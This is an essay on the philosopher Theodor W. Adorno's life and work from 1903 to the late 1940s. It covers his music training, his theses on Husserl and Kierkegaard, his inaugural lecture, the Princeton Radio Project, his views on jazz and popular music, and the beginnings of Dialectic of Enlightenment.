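# Theodor W. Adorno: his career and main works, 1903–1969

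## Music and philosophy in Frankfurt and Vienna, 1903–1933

Theodor W. Adorno (1903–1969) was a German philosopher, sociologist, music critic and composer, and a leading figure of the Frankfurt School, the group of thinkers around the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt. People read him for his criticism of mass culture, his work on what makes a person receptive to fascism, and his defence of difficult modern art. After the war he was also a public figure in West Germany. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theodor W. Adorno*, he was the most prominent challenger in the 1960s of both Karl Popper's philosophy of science and Martin Heidegger's philosophy of existence. His prose is notoriously hard to read. Many of his ideas go back to the decade before 1933, when he was training for careers in both philosophy and music.

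Adorno was born Theodor Ludwig Wiesengrund. His father, Oscar Wiesengrund, was a wealthy Frankfurt wine merchant from an assimilated Jewish family. His mother, Maria Calvelli-Adorno, a Catholic of Corsican descent, had been a professional singer, and her sister Agathe, a singer and pianist, lived with the family. The two women made sure he had piano and composition lessons early. His mother wanted her name carried on, so he signed his early work Wiesengrund-Adorno. In exile he shortened Wiesengrund, which Germans heard as Jewish, to an initial.

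Adorno's first philosophy teacher was Siegfried Kracauer, a critic and family friend fourteen years his senior. While Adorno was still at school, the two read Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* together on Saturday afternoons, and they later went on to Hegel and Kierkegaard. Adorno said in 1964 that he owed more to these readings than to any academic teacher. He mainly learned a way of reading from them. Kracauer treated a philosophical book as a coded text that revealed the historical situation behind it, and he looked for a system's inconsistencies before admiring its coherence. Howlett (2023), in *Breaking Out of Immanence*, argues that scholars have given too much of the credit for this method to another friend, the critic and philosopher Walter Benjamin, and too little to Kracauer. Kracauer also passed on his enthusiasm for Kierkegaard, and joked in 1923 that if Adorno ever declared his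 love to a young lady, she would need to have read Kierkegaard's complete works to understand him.

*Adorno-Konferenz 1983* records that Adorno entered the university in Frankfurt at seventeen to study philosophy, musicology, psychology and sociology. He had his doctorate at twenty. His supervisor was Hans Cornelius, a neo-Kantian who wanted to rebuild the theory of knowledge on Kant's foundations. The 1924 dissertation deals with Edmund Husserl's phenomenology, a method of describing how things present themselves to consciousness. Adorno found a contradiction in Husserl, who bases all knowledge of things on what consciousness immediately has but treats the thing itself as beyond consciousness. Adorno followed Cornelius in resolving it, arguing that a thing is a lawful connection among experiences, with nothing further behind them. The dissertation is competent student work, and its position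 is close to the opposite of what Adorno later taught about subjects and objects.

Adorno was adventurous in music. In the summer of 1924 he heard three fragments from Alban Berg's opera *Wozzeck* in Frankfurt and introduced himself to the composer, and early in 1925 he moved to Vienna to study with him. Wiggershaus, in *Theodor W. Adorno (1903-1969)*, quotes a letter in which Berg warned his pupil that a person so thorough would one day have to decide between Kant and Beethoven, though Adorno never quite did. His pieces for string quartet were performed in Vienna in 1926 and a set of his songs in Berlin in 1929, and between 1921 and 1932 he published over a hundred articles on music. From 1928 to 1930 he helped edit the Viennese journal *Anbruch*, which he tried to turn into a platform for the radical composers around Arnold Schoenberg, Berg's own teacher.

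Schoenberg had given up keys before the First World War, so his music had no home note and dissonances no longer had to resolve. In the early 1920s he developed the twelve-tone technique to give such music order. The composer arranges all twelve notes of the chromatic scale in a fixed sequence, called a row, and derives the melodies and chords of the piece from it, using it forwards, backwards, upside down or from another starting pitch.

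Adorno's reason for siding with this music was historical. In the essay "Reaction and Progress" (1930), he argued that the sounds available to a composer carry the marks of their earlier use, and that a chord that was daring in 1800 may be worn out a century later. Composers who go back to it, as he thought Stravinsky and Hindemith did in their neoclassical works, pretend to a common language that their society no longer has. "No cathedral can be built if no community desires one," he had written as a young reviewer. The same argument also applies to the twelve-tone technique, at least when it is treated as a rule. If no musical system is valid for all time, the row has no natural authority either. In a 1934 letter to the composer Ernst Krenek, Adorno objected that sonata composers had varied their motifs to work something out in the course of a piece, while the technique turns this variation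 into a form that is complete before the piece begins. The row then guarantees an order whether or not anybody can hear one. Adorno, who had written strict twelve-tone piano pieces himself, made this criticism at length in the later *Philosophy of New Music*.

Meanwhile Adorno needed a habilitation, the second, larger thesis that qualifies a scholar to teach at a German university. He wrote one for Cornelius on the concept of the unconscious, in which he tried to fit Freud's discovery into a Kantian theory of the mind. He argued that psychoanalysis can investigate and know the unconscious, and he used Freud against writers such as Oswald Spengler who had made it a dark, creative force. He worked on the thesis for eighteen months, but when Cornelius read the complete draft in November 1927, he advised Adorno to withdraw it because it was too close to Cornelius's own philosophy and contained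 too little that was new. Adorno had imitated Cornelius at least partly on purpose. Two years earlier, the examiners at Frankfurt had found Benjamin's original and very obscure thesis incomprehensible, and Howlett explains that Adorno did not dare to submit a genuine piece of work to the same people.

### Reification

In Vienna in June 1925 Adorno met György Lukács, the Hungarian Marxist who had published *History and Class Consciousness* two years earlier. They talked for three hours, much of that time about Kierkegaard, whom Lukács attacked so fiercely that Adorno was dismayed. Adorno nonetheless took from Lukács's book the concept of reification, the social concept he relied on most in his early philosophy. Reification is the condition in which relations between people, and people's own activity, appear as things with a power of their own.

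In *The Fetishism of Commodities and the Secret Thereof*, a section of *Capital* (1867), Marx imagines producers who work privately and independently. They depend on one another, since each lives on what the others make, but this dependence becomes visible only when they exchange goods. A weaver and a smith divide up the work of society, but their relation takes the form of a ratio, so much linen for so much iron. Once custom has steadied these ratios, they look like natural properties of the goods, and a ton of iron seems to equal two ounces of gold in value much as a pound of one equals a pound of the other in weight. The ratios also shift regardless of what any producer wants or foresees, so the producers are governed by the movements of their own products. Marx calls this fetishism, by analogy with religions in which people invent beings and then treat them as independent and alive. A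 medieval serf was unfree but had no such illusion, because he knew that he gave his lord a definite amount of his own labour.

In *Reification and the Consciousness of the Proletariat*, Lukács (1923) asked how far commodity exchange could shape the rest of life. Trade is very old, he grants, but for most of history it stayed at the edges of society. Under modern capitalism, workers sell their capacity to work, so their own activity becomes a commodity that operates independently of them. The factory then divides the work into small timed operations. Nobody makes a whole article any more, a worker's personal qualities count mainly as sources of error, and he watches the process almost as a spectator. Lukács finds the same attitude in the judge who applies statutes mechanically, in the official with his files and, in its most grotesque form, in the journalist who sells his temperament and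 convictions. People come to regard even their own abilities as things they own. Society has become a "second nature", which human beings made but which seems unalterable.

Lukács's argument is stronger for law than for journalism and marriage. For law he gives a cause, taken from the sociologist Max Weber, which is that a firm with expensive machinery needs courts whose decisions it can calculate in advance. For journalism and marriage he relies mostly on resemblance, which is weaker evidence because an office can reduce people to files without selling anything. Adorno adopted Lukács's account of reification but not his view of how it would be overcome. Lukács expected the working class to see through reification, because its members are themselves the commodity, and so to grasp society as a whole and transform it. Adorno never had that confidence in the working class, and by 1931 he had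 also stopped believing that anyone's thought could grasp the whole.

### The thesis on Kierkegaard

Cornelius had retired by the time Adorno tried again, and his successor, Max Scheler, died in his first term. The chair then went to Paul Tillich, a Protestant theologian and socialist, and Adorno asked him to supervise a thesis on the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard (1813–1855). Adorno wrote it in 1929 and 1930, working so intensively that he had a breakdown in the summer. He told Berg that this time the work had nothing to do with its official function. Tillich and Max Horkheimer, a philosopher Adorno knew from Cornelius's seminars, examined the thesis, and the university accepted it in February 1931. A heavily revised version, *Kierkegaard: Construction of the Aesthetic*, dedicated to Kracauer, came out in 1933, within two months of Hitler's appointment as chancellor.

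Kierkegaard describes three stages of life. In the aesthetic stage, a person lives for immediate experience, for pleasure and mood. In the ethical stage, he chooses a self and commits to it, for example in a marriage. In the religious stage, he stands alone before God and believes by a leap that reasoning cannot justify. Kierkegaard published many of his books under pseudonyms, each belonging to a stage, because he wanted to push readers into a decision and thought a plainly stated doctrine could not do that. He was in fashion in Germany in the 1920s, and Heidegger and others had learned from him to begin philosophy with the existing individual.

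Adorno sets aside the authors Kierkegaard invented for his books, reads the books as one system, and asks whether that system bears any relation to the real world. Using a technique he took from Benjamin, he also takes Kierkegaard's metaphors out of context and reads them literally, hoping to find meanings Kierkegaard did not intend. In his report, Tillich compared the argument to a piece of fabric. Its steps do not build on each other, and the same few themes recur throughout.

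Adorno's main charge against Kierkegaard is "objectless inwardness". It rests on an assumption that Adorno took from Hegel and called mediation. People grasp things through concepts, and the things in turn determine what the concepts contain, so thought that breaks off contact with its objects ends up empty. Adorno argues that Kierkegaard breaks off this contact. The self in Kierkegaard's books finds the outer world accidental and dark, and looks for meaning within itself. But it can only get its content from the world it has turned away from, so it takes that content from society without examining it. Kierkegaard allows for society under the name of the "situation", in which outer circumstances matter only as the occasion for an individual's decision.

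Adorno explains Kierkegaard's thinking sociologically. Kierkegaard lived for most of his life on money inherited from his father. With no employer and no business to run, he could look at capitalism from a certain distance and hate what it did to people, but he was powerless against it. Adorno argues that Kierkegaard therefore condemned "the external world" in general, when he should have condemned a particular economic order, and withdrew into himself.

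Adorno's most famous piece of evidence is the window mirror, a common fitting in well-to-do nineteenth-century apartments that let a person sitting indoors see the street. Kierkegaard uses it as an image of reflection, the mind working on what it takes in. Adorno points out that the mirror projects an endless row of apartment buildings into the isolated living room. The room seems to subordinate the street, which appears there only as a picture, but the row of buildings also marks where the room ends. Kierkegaard's self likewise subordinates its situation and is still defined by it. Among the furnishings, flowers stand for organic life and pictures of the sea for eternity. Their owner takes them for timeless symbols, but they are bought objects that have lost any use and serve as decoration. Adorno therefore finds reified things passing as nature within the inner life that was meant to be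 a shelter from society.

Adorno also wanted to rescue the aesthetic, the lowest of Kierkegaard's three stages. He thought that any truth in Kierkegaard had moved into the aesthetic images Kierkegaard looked down on, because the concrete world had left its traces in them.

The sociological part of Adorno's critique cannot refute Kierkegaard. Kierkegaard's inheritance may explain why withdrawal appealed to him, but people who live comfortably can still reach true beliefs. Adorno was aware of this, and in his inaugural lecture of 1931 he insisted that the truth of a philosophical problem is separate from the historical conditions that gave rise to it. His sociology is also selective. As Howlett notes, Adorno leaves out that Kierkegaard was a familiar figure in Copenhagen who talked with all sorts of people in its streets.

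Adorno's argument about the self's content is harder to dismiss. If everything definite in a self comes from some particular society, nobody can find the true self by subtracting society. This would refute a philosopher who held that the self is complete without a world, but Kierkegaard probably did not hold that view. His thesis that subjectivity is truth concerns how a person holds a belief and lives by it. He could accept that every self has a social class, a historical period and a home, and still deny that these facts settle how one ought to live. Adorno also partly invents the position he attacks, since he attributes to Kierkegaard a system that Kierkegaard had tried to avoid writing.

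Kierkegaard scholars have mostly been scathing about the book. Merold Westphal called it "the most irresponsible book ever written on Kierkegaard", and Marcia Morgan concluded in 2013 that it is not really about Kierkegaard at all. Peter Gordon, writing in 2016 with more interest in Adorno, found barely disguised sympathy for Kierkegaard in it. The text gives this reading some support. Adorno credits Kierkegaard with an early sense of what commodities were doing to human relations, and he says that the actual state of society entered the late pamphlets against the Danish church, which is hard to reconcile with the word "objectless". Escuela Cruz (2013) adds that both men oppose idealism through immanent critique, judging a philosophy by its own claims. The book is best read as a reinterpretation that contains one serious objection. It shows how much of a society can be present in a philosophy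 that tries to keep society out, but not that the philosophy is false.

### The Institute and the inaugural lecture

The Institute for Social Research opened in Frankfurt in 1923 as an independent centre for Marxist scholarship. Horkheimer became its director in 1930 and wanted philosophers, economists, sociologists and psychologists to work on common questions, above all how economic life, individual psychology and culture are connected. This programme led to critical theory, the study of society in order to expose and help end domination rather than to describe society as it stands. Adorno was only a contributor at this time, though his name is now almost inseparable from the Institute. In 1932 its journal printed his long essay on the social situation of music. He joined its staff in New York in 1938.

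Adorno surely gave his lecture "The Actuality of Philosophy" at the University of Frankfurt, because the university had just accepted his habilitation, though some accounts place it at the Institute. Vidal Mayor's *La actualidad de la interpretación materialista de Th. W. Adorno* places the lecture at the university in May 1931, when Adorno was a *Privatdozent*, a lecturer newly licensed to teach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also connects it with his entry into the philosophy faculty. The mistake probably arose because Horkheimer's own inaugural lecture, given that January, was about the Institute.

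Adorno began by telling the faculty that anyone who chose philosophy as a profession today must renounce the idea that thought can grasp the whole of reality. The idealist systems had promised to derive reality from reason alone. Adorno (2024), a recent Czech translation of the lecture, describes their failure as a crisis of philosophy's claim to totality. Neither of the remedies then on offer satisfied him. He thought Heidegger's attempt to raise the question of being afresh was idealism under another name. The logical positivists, who recognised only the statements of logic and the empirical sciences as knowledge, seemed to him to narrow experience by force.

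Adorno proposed interpretation instead, and his model for it was solving a riddle. The sciences supply the elements, and the philosopher tries different arrangements until they "fall into a figure which can be read as an answer" and the question disappears. In the old riddle about the creature that walks on four legs, then two, then three, the answer, a human being, makes sense of the words without revealing a second world hidden behind them. Adorno thought philosophers had been wrong to look behind reality for its meaning, because no one had put a meaning there.

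Adorno's own example joins Kant to Marx. Kant had left philosophy with the problem of how we can speak of the thing in itself, that is, of things as they are apart from our knowledge of them. Adorno suggested that if someone grouped the findings about modern society around the form of the commodity, this problem might vanish, without being solved or exposed as a mere effect of economic conditions. The reason is roughly that people who meet the products of their own labour as alien objects with unknown laws will find it obvious that the inside of things is closed to knowledge, while people in another society might not. Adorno put this forward only as a possibility and did not carry out the analysis in the lecture.

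It is hard to know when a figure is the right one. A question can disappear because somebody has answered it, but also because people have lost interest or a clever arrangement has distracted them. Adorno compared a good interpretation to a key that makes reality spring open. This offers a test of sorts, but while everybody can see whether a key has opened a door, people dispute whether an interpretation of capitalist society has succeeded.

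Adorno took nearly all of the lecture's method from Benjamin. In *The Origin of German Tragic Drama* (1928), the published form of his failed thesis, Benjamin had written that ideas are related to things as constellations are to stars. A constellation adds no stars but shows how the existing ones are related. Adorno was thus recommending to the Frankfurt faculty a method it had rejected six years earlier, though he had changed it. *Riddlework I (2018)* distinguishes his use of the riddle from Benjamin's, and one difference is clear from the lecture. Adorno's figures are things that people construct and must test against reality, while Benjamin had treated ideas as existing in their own right. The Kierkegaard book also owes so much to Benjamin that his friend Gershom Scholem called it "sublime plagiarism". Benjamin did not mind, and wrote to Adorno that there was still something like a shared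 work between them. Howlett thinks the accusation would be fair if certain pages, such as those on Kierkegaard and the baroque, were typical of the whole book.

The lecture also departed somewhat from the views of Horkheimer, who hoped that combining research from many disciplines would yield a theory of society. Adorno kept the division of labour between philosophy and the sciences but doubted that scientific results would add up to a whole, and he wanted the interpreter to start from small details. "The Idea of Natural History", a paper of 1932, developed this further. In it, "nature" means whatever appears fated and always the same, and "history" means the appearance of something new. Adorno claims that each can turn into the other. What looks like fate may prove to be the work of human beings, as Lukács had said of second nature, and what was once new can harden until it looks like fate.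 Adorno wants the critic to catch arrangements while they still show that they arose and can pass away. He had taught for only two years when the Nazis expelled him from the university in 1933.

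## Exile in Oxford and New York, 1933–1941

Adorno badly misjudged the Nazi regime. On 15 April 1933 he wrote from Berlin to Kracauer, who had fled to Paris, and advised him to come back. He said Germany was perfectly calm and he thought conditions would settle. Müller-Doohm (2022), in *Erfahrungen in der Fremde*, finds the same political naivety in a letter to Benjamin from that month predicting an early end to Nazi rule. In July the authorities searched Adorno's house, and in the autumn they took away his post and his right to teach, classing him as a "half-Jew". He still hoped to stay in Germany until the regime fell, but his father pressed him to look for work in Britain.

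The same hope that the regime would soon collapse helps explain Adorno's most embarrassing publication, a review in the June 1934 issue of *Die Musik*. It covered Herbert Müntzel's cycle of choruses on poems by Baldur von Schirach, the leader of the Hitler Youth. Adorno praised the cycle, remarked that its choice of texts made it consciously National Socialist, and borrowed a phrase from Goebbels. When a Frankfurt student newspaper confronted him with the review in 1963, he said that he regretted it and explained the offending phrases as tactical concessions by someone who had expected the regime to fall soon. His letters of 1933 confirm that he expected this, but they don't explain why he needed to review the songs at all.

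Adorno enrolled at Merton College, Oxford, in June 1934 as an "advanced student" of philosophy, with the help of a British council for refugee scholars. He was thirty and already had a doctorate and a habilitation. Some of the Oxford philosophers disliked him and others did not take him seriously. His supervisor was Gilbert Ryle, who knew the German phenomenologists well. Adorno kept visiting Germany and grew more pessimistic about events there. In February 1938, just before he sailed for New York, he wrote to Horkheimer that the Jews still in Germany would almost certainly be exterminated.

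At Oxford Adorno returned to Husserl, the subject of his dissertation, and wrote most of the critique he published in 1956, which appeared in English as *Against Epistemology*. In it he criticizes the search for a first certainty on which all other knowledge can rest. A philosopher might start with what the senses immediately give, such as a patch of red, but to state this and build on it he needs the concept of red, which the senses do not give. Thought cannot come first either, because it requires something to think about and a living person to do the thinking. Adorno concluded that nothing can be first, since whatever a philosopher puts first depends on something else.

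Husserl had shown that the laws of logic are not generalisations about how people think, since a contradiction remains a contradiction however many people accept it. Adorno agreed, but he thought Husserl then treated logical propositions as objects existing by themselves and forgot the human activity behind them. This criticism extends the charge of reification to the theory of knowledge. The argument against a first certainty is strong and does not depend on sociology. The charge of reification is weaker, because an account of how people came to reason does not determine whether an inference is valid. Adorno denied that he was reducing logic to its social origins, but this leaves it unclear what those origins contribute.

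### The dispute with Benjamin

In "The Work of Art in the Age of Mechanical Reproduction" (1936), Benjamin argued that photography and film destroy the "aura" of art, the authority a unique object has from its place in a tradition. He welcomed this because he thought aura came from religious ritual, and that art might now serve politics, since a cinema audience could judge what it saw in the relaxed, expert way that spectators judge a sports match.

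Adorno answered in a long letter in March 1936. He accepted that aura was in decline, but objected that Benjamin credited the cinema with all the progress. He argued that a composer like Schoenberg, who follows the technical demands of his material, also strips music of its magic. He saw nothing revolutionary in the laughter of a cinema audience. He called advanced art and popular art "torn halves of an integral freedom", both damaged by capitalism, and said that one could not simply add them together again. The two men disagreed less about the facts than it seems, because Benjamin was describing what film made possible and Adorno was describing what the studios were doing with it. Benjamin himself had noted that the studios manufactured a substitute aura in the cult of the star.

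Adorno's fuller reply was "On the Fetish-Character in Music and the Regression of Listening" (1938), which *Adorno and the political economy of communication* treats as the precursor of his later analysis of the culture industry. He took the term "fetish-character" from Marx. He claimed that concert-goers admire the famous conductor, the big voice or the old violin, and that a man who has bought an expensive ticket for Toscanini is really worshipping the money he paid for it. He used "regression" to mean that listeners lose the ability to follow a whole piece and wait for the parts they know.

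A harsher exchange followed that November, when Adorno wrote to Benjamin from New York rejecting a study of Baudelaire that Benjamin had written for the Institute's journal. He complained that Benjamin connected poems directly with economic facts, such as verses about wine with the wine tax, without showing how society as a whole linked them. The complaint was somewhat inconsistent, since Adorno had himself made so much of Kierkegaard's window mirror. Benjamin, living in Paris on a stipend from the Institute, wrote a new essay, which the journal printed. On 26 September 1940, while fleeing the Germans, he killed himself with morphine. Adorno wrote to Scholem that Benjamin would have been safe if he had held out for twelve more hours.

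In the late 1960s, critics on the West German left and, from a different standpoint, Hannah Arendt accused Adorno and the Institute of exploiting Benjamin's poverty to control what he wrote. Benjamin was under pressure, since he lived on the Institute's money and could hardly ignore a rejection from it. The 1938 letter is less consistent with the idea that Adorno wanted to remove the Marxism from Benjamin's work, because in it he complained that the Marxism was crude.

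### The radio project

Adorno came to New York in February 1938 with two half-time jobs, one at the Institute and one at the Princeton Radio Research Project, funded by the Rockefeller Foundation, where he was to direct the study of music. Pooley (2021), in *Data dependencies and funding prospects*, explains that the commercial networks had just won a political fight with educators over control of American radio. John Marshall, the foundation's officer in charge, hoped research on listeners would persuade the networks that educational programmes need not cost them their profits. The grant therefore covered only research on audiences within the existing commercial system. Frank Stanton, head of research at the CBS network, had helped draft the proposal, served as an associate director and supplied much of the data.

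The director was Paul Lazarsfeld, a Viennese psychologist and former socialist youth leader who ran a research centre in a disused brewery in Newark. He wanted to learn why people listened to the radio and what part it played in their lives, and to develop research methods, for which radio was a convenient subject. Fleck (2011), in *A Transatlantic History of the Social Sciences*, prints the letters in which Lazarsfeld recruited Adorno. Lazarsfeld hoped to make the music section a "hunting-ground for the 'European approach'", which was more theoretical than American research and more pessimistic about technical progress. But he insisted that Adorno's work end with actual research among listeners.

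Adorno answered that the decisive information was about how radio was produced, since consumption depended on production. He proposed to interview operators, technicians and artists, and to analyse listeners' letters. Lazarsfeld replied that the grant did not cover research on musicians' working conditions, so they had identified their main disagreement before Adorno sailed.

Adorno and Lazarsfeld clashed over method, most visibly over the "program analyzer", a device that Lazarsfeld and Stanton invented. Up to ten people listened to a broadcast and pressed buttons to show what they liked and disliked, and the machine recorded their responses on a moving paper tape. Adorno thought it hopelessly inadequate to anything as complex as music. He later wrote that when the project asked him to "measure culture", he reflected that culture might be precisely the condition that excludes a mentality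 able to measure it.

Adorno's remark is well put but unfair to the inventors. In *Radio Research 1942–1943* they described listening as a complex and often fleeting experience, which was why they recorded it as it happened. They later used the tape mainly to find moments to ask about in long interviews. Adorno's better objection was that the researchers measured reactions without examining the music itself. A listener may dislike bar forty because he stopped following the music in bar ten, and button presses cannot show this unless somebody also analyses the piece.

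### A symphony at home

Adorno attempted such an analysis in "The Radio Symphony", an essay that Lazarsfeld and Stanton published in *Radio Research 1941*. He asked whether a symphony was still a symphony when heard through a loudspeaker. Radio enthusiasts at the time liked to say that farmers' wives on the prairie could now hear great music while they did the housework.

In Adorno's account, Beethoven builds a symphonic movement out of very small elements and varies them continually, so that even a returning figure has a new function. The listener understands the first bar only on hearing the last. In a good performance, the movement seems to last a single moment rather than seven or fifteen minutes.

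This effect needs a wide range between loud and soft. The short motif that opens Beethoven's Fifth Symphony has little melodic interest, but an orchestra in a hall can play it with enough force to make it the basis for everything that follows. When the motif later grows from a whisper to full volume, its return sounds important. The radio of the 1930s compressed this range, and people at home turned the volume down further to suit the room. Without the contrast in volume, the motif only repeats, and because it is so simple, the repetition seems pointless. Adorno compared the result to a cathedral reduced to the size of a table.

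Radio also blurred the tone colours. Beethoven often divides a melody among first violins, second violins and violas, giving the more important notes to the brighter first violins, but on the radio all three sections sounded alike. With both kinds of contrast weakened, the movement breaks up into a series of neat tunes, and people listen for the ones they recognise. Adorno called this "quotation listening". He also criticised the concert hall. Sound that surrounds an audience can work like a drug, as he thought it did in Wagner, and he counted the loss of that effect on radio as progress.

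Parts of the argument are dated because the equipment has improved. Adorno himself expected FM broadcasting to remove the constant background hiss he called the "hear-stripe", and stereo recording later restored much of what he missed. His point about the volume of a living room still holds.

The larger difficulty is that Adorno infers how people listen from how radio sounds, without checking. In the same book, Edward Suchman reported on 800 listeners to a serious music programme on the New York station WNYC. He found that some would never have become interested in such music without radio, though usually someone they knew had encouraged them too. Adorno could reply that these people had learned to enjoy tunes rather than symphonies. He may have been right, but finding out would have required testing how well they followed a symphonic movement, which was much the kind of study Lazarsfeld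 was asking him for.

### Popular music and jazz

In *On Popular Music* (1941), written with the assistance of the sociologist George Simpson, Adorno argued that standardisation separates popular from serious music. In a hit song, the chorus has thirty-two bars, the melody stays within a range of an octave and one note, and each part begins and ends with the most basic harmonies, whatever happens in between. The listener knows this framework in advance, so any detail could be exchanged for another. In Beethoven, by contrast, a theme gets its meaning from its place in one particular piece.

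Adorno acknowledged that jazz arrangements were rhythmically more complicated than anything in Haydn or Mozart, and that popular songwriters used richer chords. But he thought that the song "hears for the listener", who takes these complications as decorations on a familiar pattern.

Adorno argued that songs followed the same patterns because publishers had once competed by imitating whatever succeeded, and the few large companies that later came to control the business fixed those patterns and enforced them. He did not attribute the sameness to factory production, since people still wrote songs by hand and a song that broke the rules would have cost no more to write.

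Standardisation would put people off if they noticed it, so it needs what Adorno called pseudo-individualisation, small differences that make a mass product seem freely chosen. Fans debated "swing" against "sweet" bands, such as Benny Goodman against Guy Lombardo, though in his view the material was much the same. His main example was improvisation. The harmony and metre are fixed even when a jazz soloist seems to play whatever he likes, and Adorno thought the few remaining possibilities had soon become clichés.

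Adorno relied on Duncan MacDougald's study of "plugging", which also appeared in *Radio Research 1941*, for how the industry promoted songs. Publishers' agents worked towards a "drive week", when they persuaded as many bandleaders as possible to play a song on the networks. The trade papers counted the performances, and sponsors chose songs from the top of the count. A cigarette company's programme introduced "Day In–Day Out" as a coming hit on 22 August 1939, and it was number one by 21 October. But MacDougald also reported that if sheet-music sales did not rise after drive week, the publisher dropped the song as a "dog". The public could therefore still reject a song, which is hard to explain with Adorno's theory.

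Adorno's writing on jazz has harmed his reputation more than anything else from these years. He published "Farewell to Jazz" in 1933 and, under the pseudonym Hektor Rottweiler, "On Jazz" in 1936. "On Jazz" argues that the rebellion in syncopation is only apparent, because the displaced accents always return to the beat. Adorno took this to represent an individual who protests and then conforms. The historian and jazz critic Eric Hobsbawm thought these some of the stupidest pages ever written about jazz.

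The best defence of Adorno's writing on jazz comes from the musicologist J. Bradford Robinson, who showed that "jazz" in Weimar Germany mostly meant commercial dance music by local bands that had little connection to what black musicians played in Chicago or New York. Much of what Adorno wrote is accurate as a description of dance-band routine. But this defence covers only the earlier essays. By 1941 he had lived in New York for three years, and he repeated his verdict in a 1953 essay, after bebop had emerged.

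His argument about improvisation is also too broad. It would make Bach's *Goldberg Variations* pseudo-individual, because all thirty variations follow the harmonic plan of one thirty-two-bar theme, yet nobody describes them that way. Musicians who follow a fixed scheme can still choose everything it leaves open. In jazz that includes timing, tone and the way players answer one another, which Adorno hardly discussed.

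### The end of the post

Adorno was a difficult employee. In 1938 he submitted a 160-page typescript, and Lazarsfeld told him in a long, exasperated letter that it was needlessly obscure and ignored evidence, and that circulating it would endanger the renewal of the grant. But Lazarsfeld kept him on and defended his originality to the other directors.

On 26 October 1939 Adorno explained his principles to a project seminar. Marshall attended, and Pooley says that network officials did too. Adorno told them that most radio studies were "administrative research", which examines how a central agency can get an audience to behave as the agency wishes. He distinguished an exploitative kind from a benevolent kind, which might try to bring good music to more people. In his own critical research, he asked what good music was and what happened to it in a society that produces goods for sale and concentrates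 production in fewer and fewer hands. He argued that radio music helped keep listeners from thinking critically about their social position.

Adorno's example was his study of letters to a rural station that broadcast serious music. The writers all expressed the same enthusiasm, and he believed they were repeating what the announcer had told them a cultured person should feel. A version of the talk was published in 1945 as "A Social Critique of Radio Music".

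Lazarsfeld accepted the label "administrative" and answered in the Institute's journal in 1941. He thought communications research needed critical questions about what radio was doing to human values, but he also gave an example of why critics need data. The characteristics that mark out loyal party supporters, he reported, also predict to a high degree how people who make up their minds during an election campaign will vote. Without that data, it seems obvious that the two groups vote for different reasons.

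In December 1939 Lazarsfeld pleaded with Marshall for the music study, writing that the project would have failed in its main task if it contained no social critique. Two outside readers supported Adorno, while representatives of radio stations and the music world mostly opposed him. Early in 1940 Marshall decided against Adorno and also turned down Lazarsfeld's request for a personal grant.

Pooley thinks Adorno lost his post for breaking an unwritten ban on examining the industry. He compares the case to that of James Rorty, a journalist the project hired to study news commentators. Rorty kept interviewing the commentators instead of their listeners, and Lazarsfeld dropped him in 1939. Marshall's diary also supports Pooley's view. Marshall wrote that Adorno's work would put the industry on the defensive and make it more likely to excuse its faults than to correct them.

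In their memoirs, published side by side in 1969, Lazarsfeld and Adorno both attributed the break to differences of method. But Adorno added that he could not claim to have strictly obeyed the charter, which ruled out studying the commercial system itself. Lazarsfeld later reproached himself for not trying hard enough to build Adorno's ideas into the research.

Fleck trusts neither memoir and blames Adorno's arrogance. He notes that Marshall doubted Adorno could finish anything without a co-author, and that in a 1973 interview Marshall recalled Adorno saying in company that the project was at the mercy of "a young ignoramus", meaning Marshall. But Marshall also said in that interview that he had consulted people from the music business before deciding.

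Adorno's method was also less purely theoretical than the memoirs suggest. He interviewed listeners, ran large surveys with help from the staff, and supervised an experiment on how people judge popular songs. Fleck points out that the editors of Adorno's collected works left out the writings that best fitted the project's methods, which has made him look more hostile to empirical research than he was.

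Criticism of business was not enough by itself to get work suppressed. Lazarsfeld and Stanton, who worked at CBS, published both "The Radio Symphony" and MacDougald's exposure of plugging, and thanked Marshall at the front of the book. Still, the two explanations are hard to separate. The foundation had paid for research that would reconcile educators with the networks, so it considered a finding useful if a network might act on it. A critic who traced the faults of radio music to commercial ownership could offer the networks very little they could use, however clearly he wrote. Adorno's manner and his unfinished manuscripts made it easy to refuse him, but the purpose of the grant would probably have excluded his main question anyway.

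Adorno could be practical when he had the chance. On 22 February 1940 he introduced a concert of music by Schoenberg, Eisler, Zemlinsky and Krenek on New York's city station (WNYC, 2011). The station then offered him a weekly music appreciation programme because of his critique of a similar one on NBC. In March Lazarsfeld told Marshall about the offer and said hopefully that it was the kind of direct application the foundation wanted. Marshall met Adorno again in June 1941 and came away convinced that the work had substantial value and rather unhappy about his own decision, but he found no money for it.

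Adorno left behind at least three book-length manuscripts on radio. The material for his planned book, *Current of Music*, appeared only decades after his death. In November 1941 he followed Horkheimer to Los Angeles, where they used some of the book's ideas in their chapter on the culture industry.

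## The books written in Los Angeles, 1941–1949

Horkheimer had moved to California earlier in 1941, partly on medical advice. He mainly hoped to work out the philosophical basis of critical theory there with Adorno, as Kettler and Wheatland explain in *How can we tell it to the children?* Adorno rented a house in Brentwood, on the west side of Los Angeles, within a few miles of Thomas Mann, Schoenberg, Bertolt Brecht and the composer Hanns Eisler. Once the United States entered the war, it classed German refugees as enemy aliens. From March 1942 Adorno had to be at home between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m., and he needed permission to travel more than five miles. He became an American citizen late in 1943.

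### Dialectic of Enlightenment

Horkheimer and Adorno wrote most of *Dialectic of Enlightenment* between 1942 and 1944. In their later prefaces, included in the 2002 translation, they recall dictating long stretches of it together. In 1944 they circulated a mimeographed version, dedicated to their colleague Friedrich Pollock on his fiftieth birthday. They toned down its Marxist vocabulary before an Amsterdam publisher released the book in 1947, and it found readers slowly.

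Horkheimer and Adorno wanted to know why humanity was "sinking into a new kind of barbarism" when science and industry were more productive than ever. They looked for the origins of fascism in enlightenment itself, rather than treating it as simply a relapse into unreason. By enlightenment they meant the whole advance of thought since antiquity, including the eighteenth-century movement.

Their argument starts from the fear of early human beings, who faced a nature much stronger than themselves and could feel safe only when nothing remained unknown. Magic was one response to this fear, and science was a later one. Horkheimer and Adorno take the English philosopher Francis Bacon (1561–1626) as the spokesman for science, because he valued knowledge for the power it gave over nature and cared little about the satisfaction of knowing the truth.

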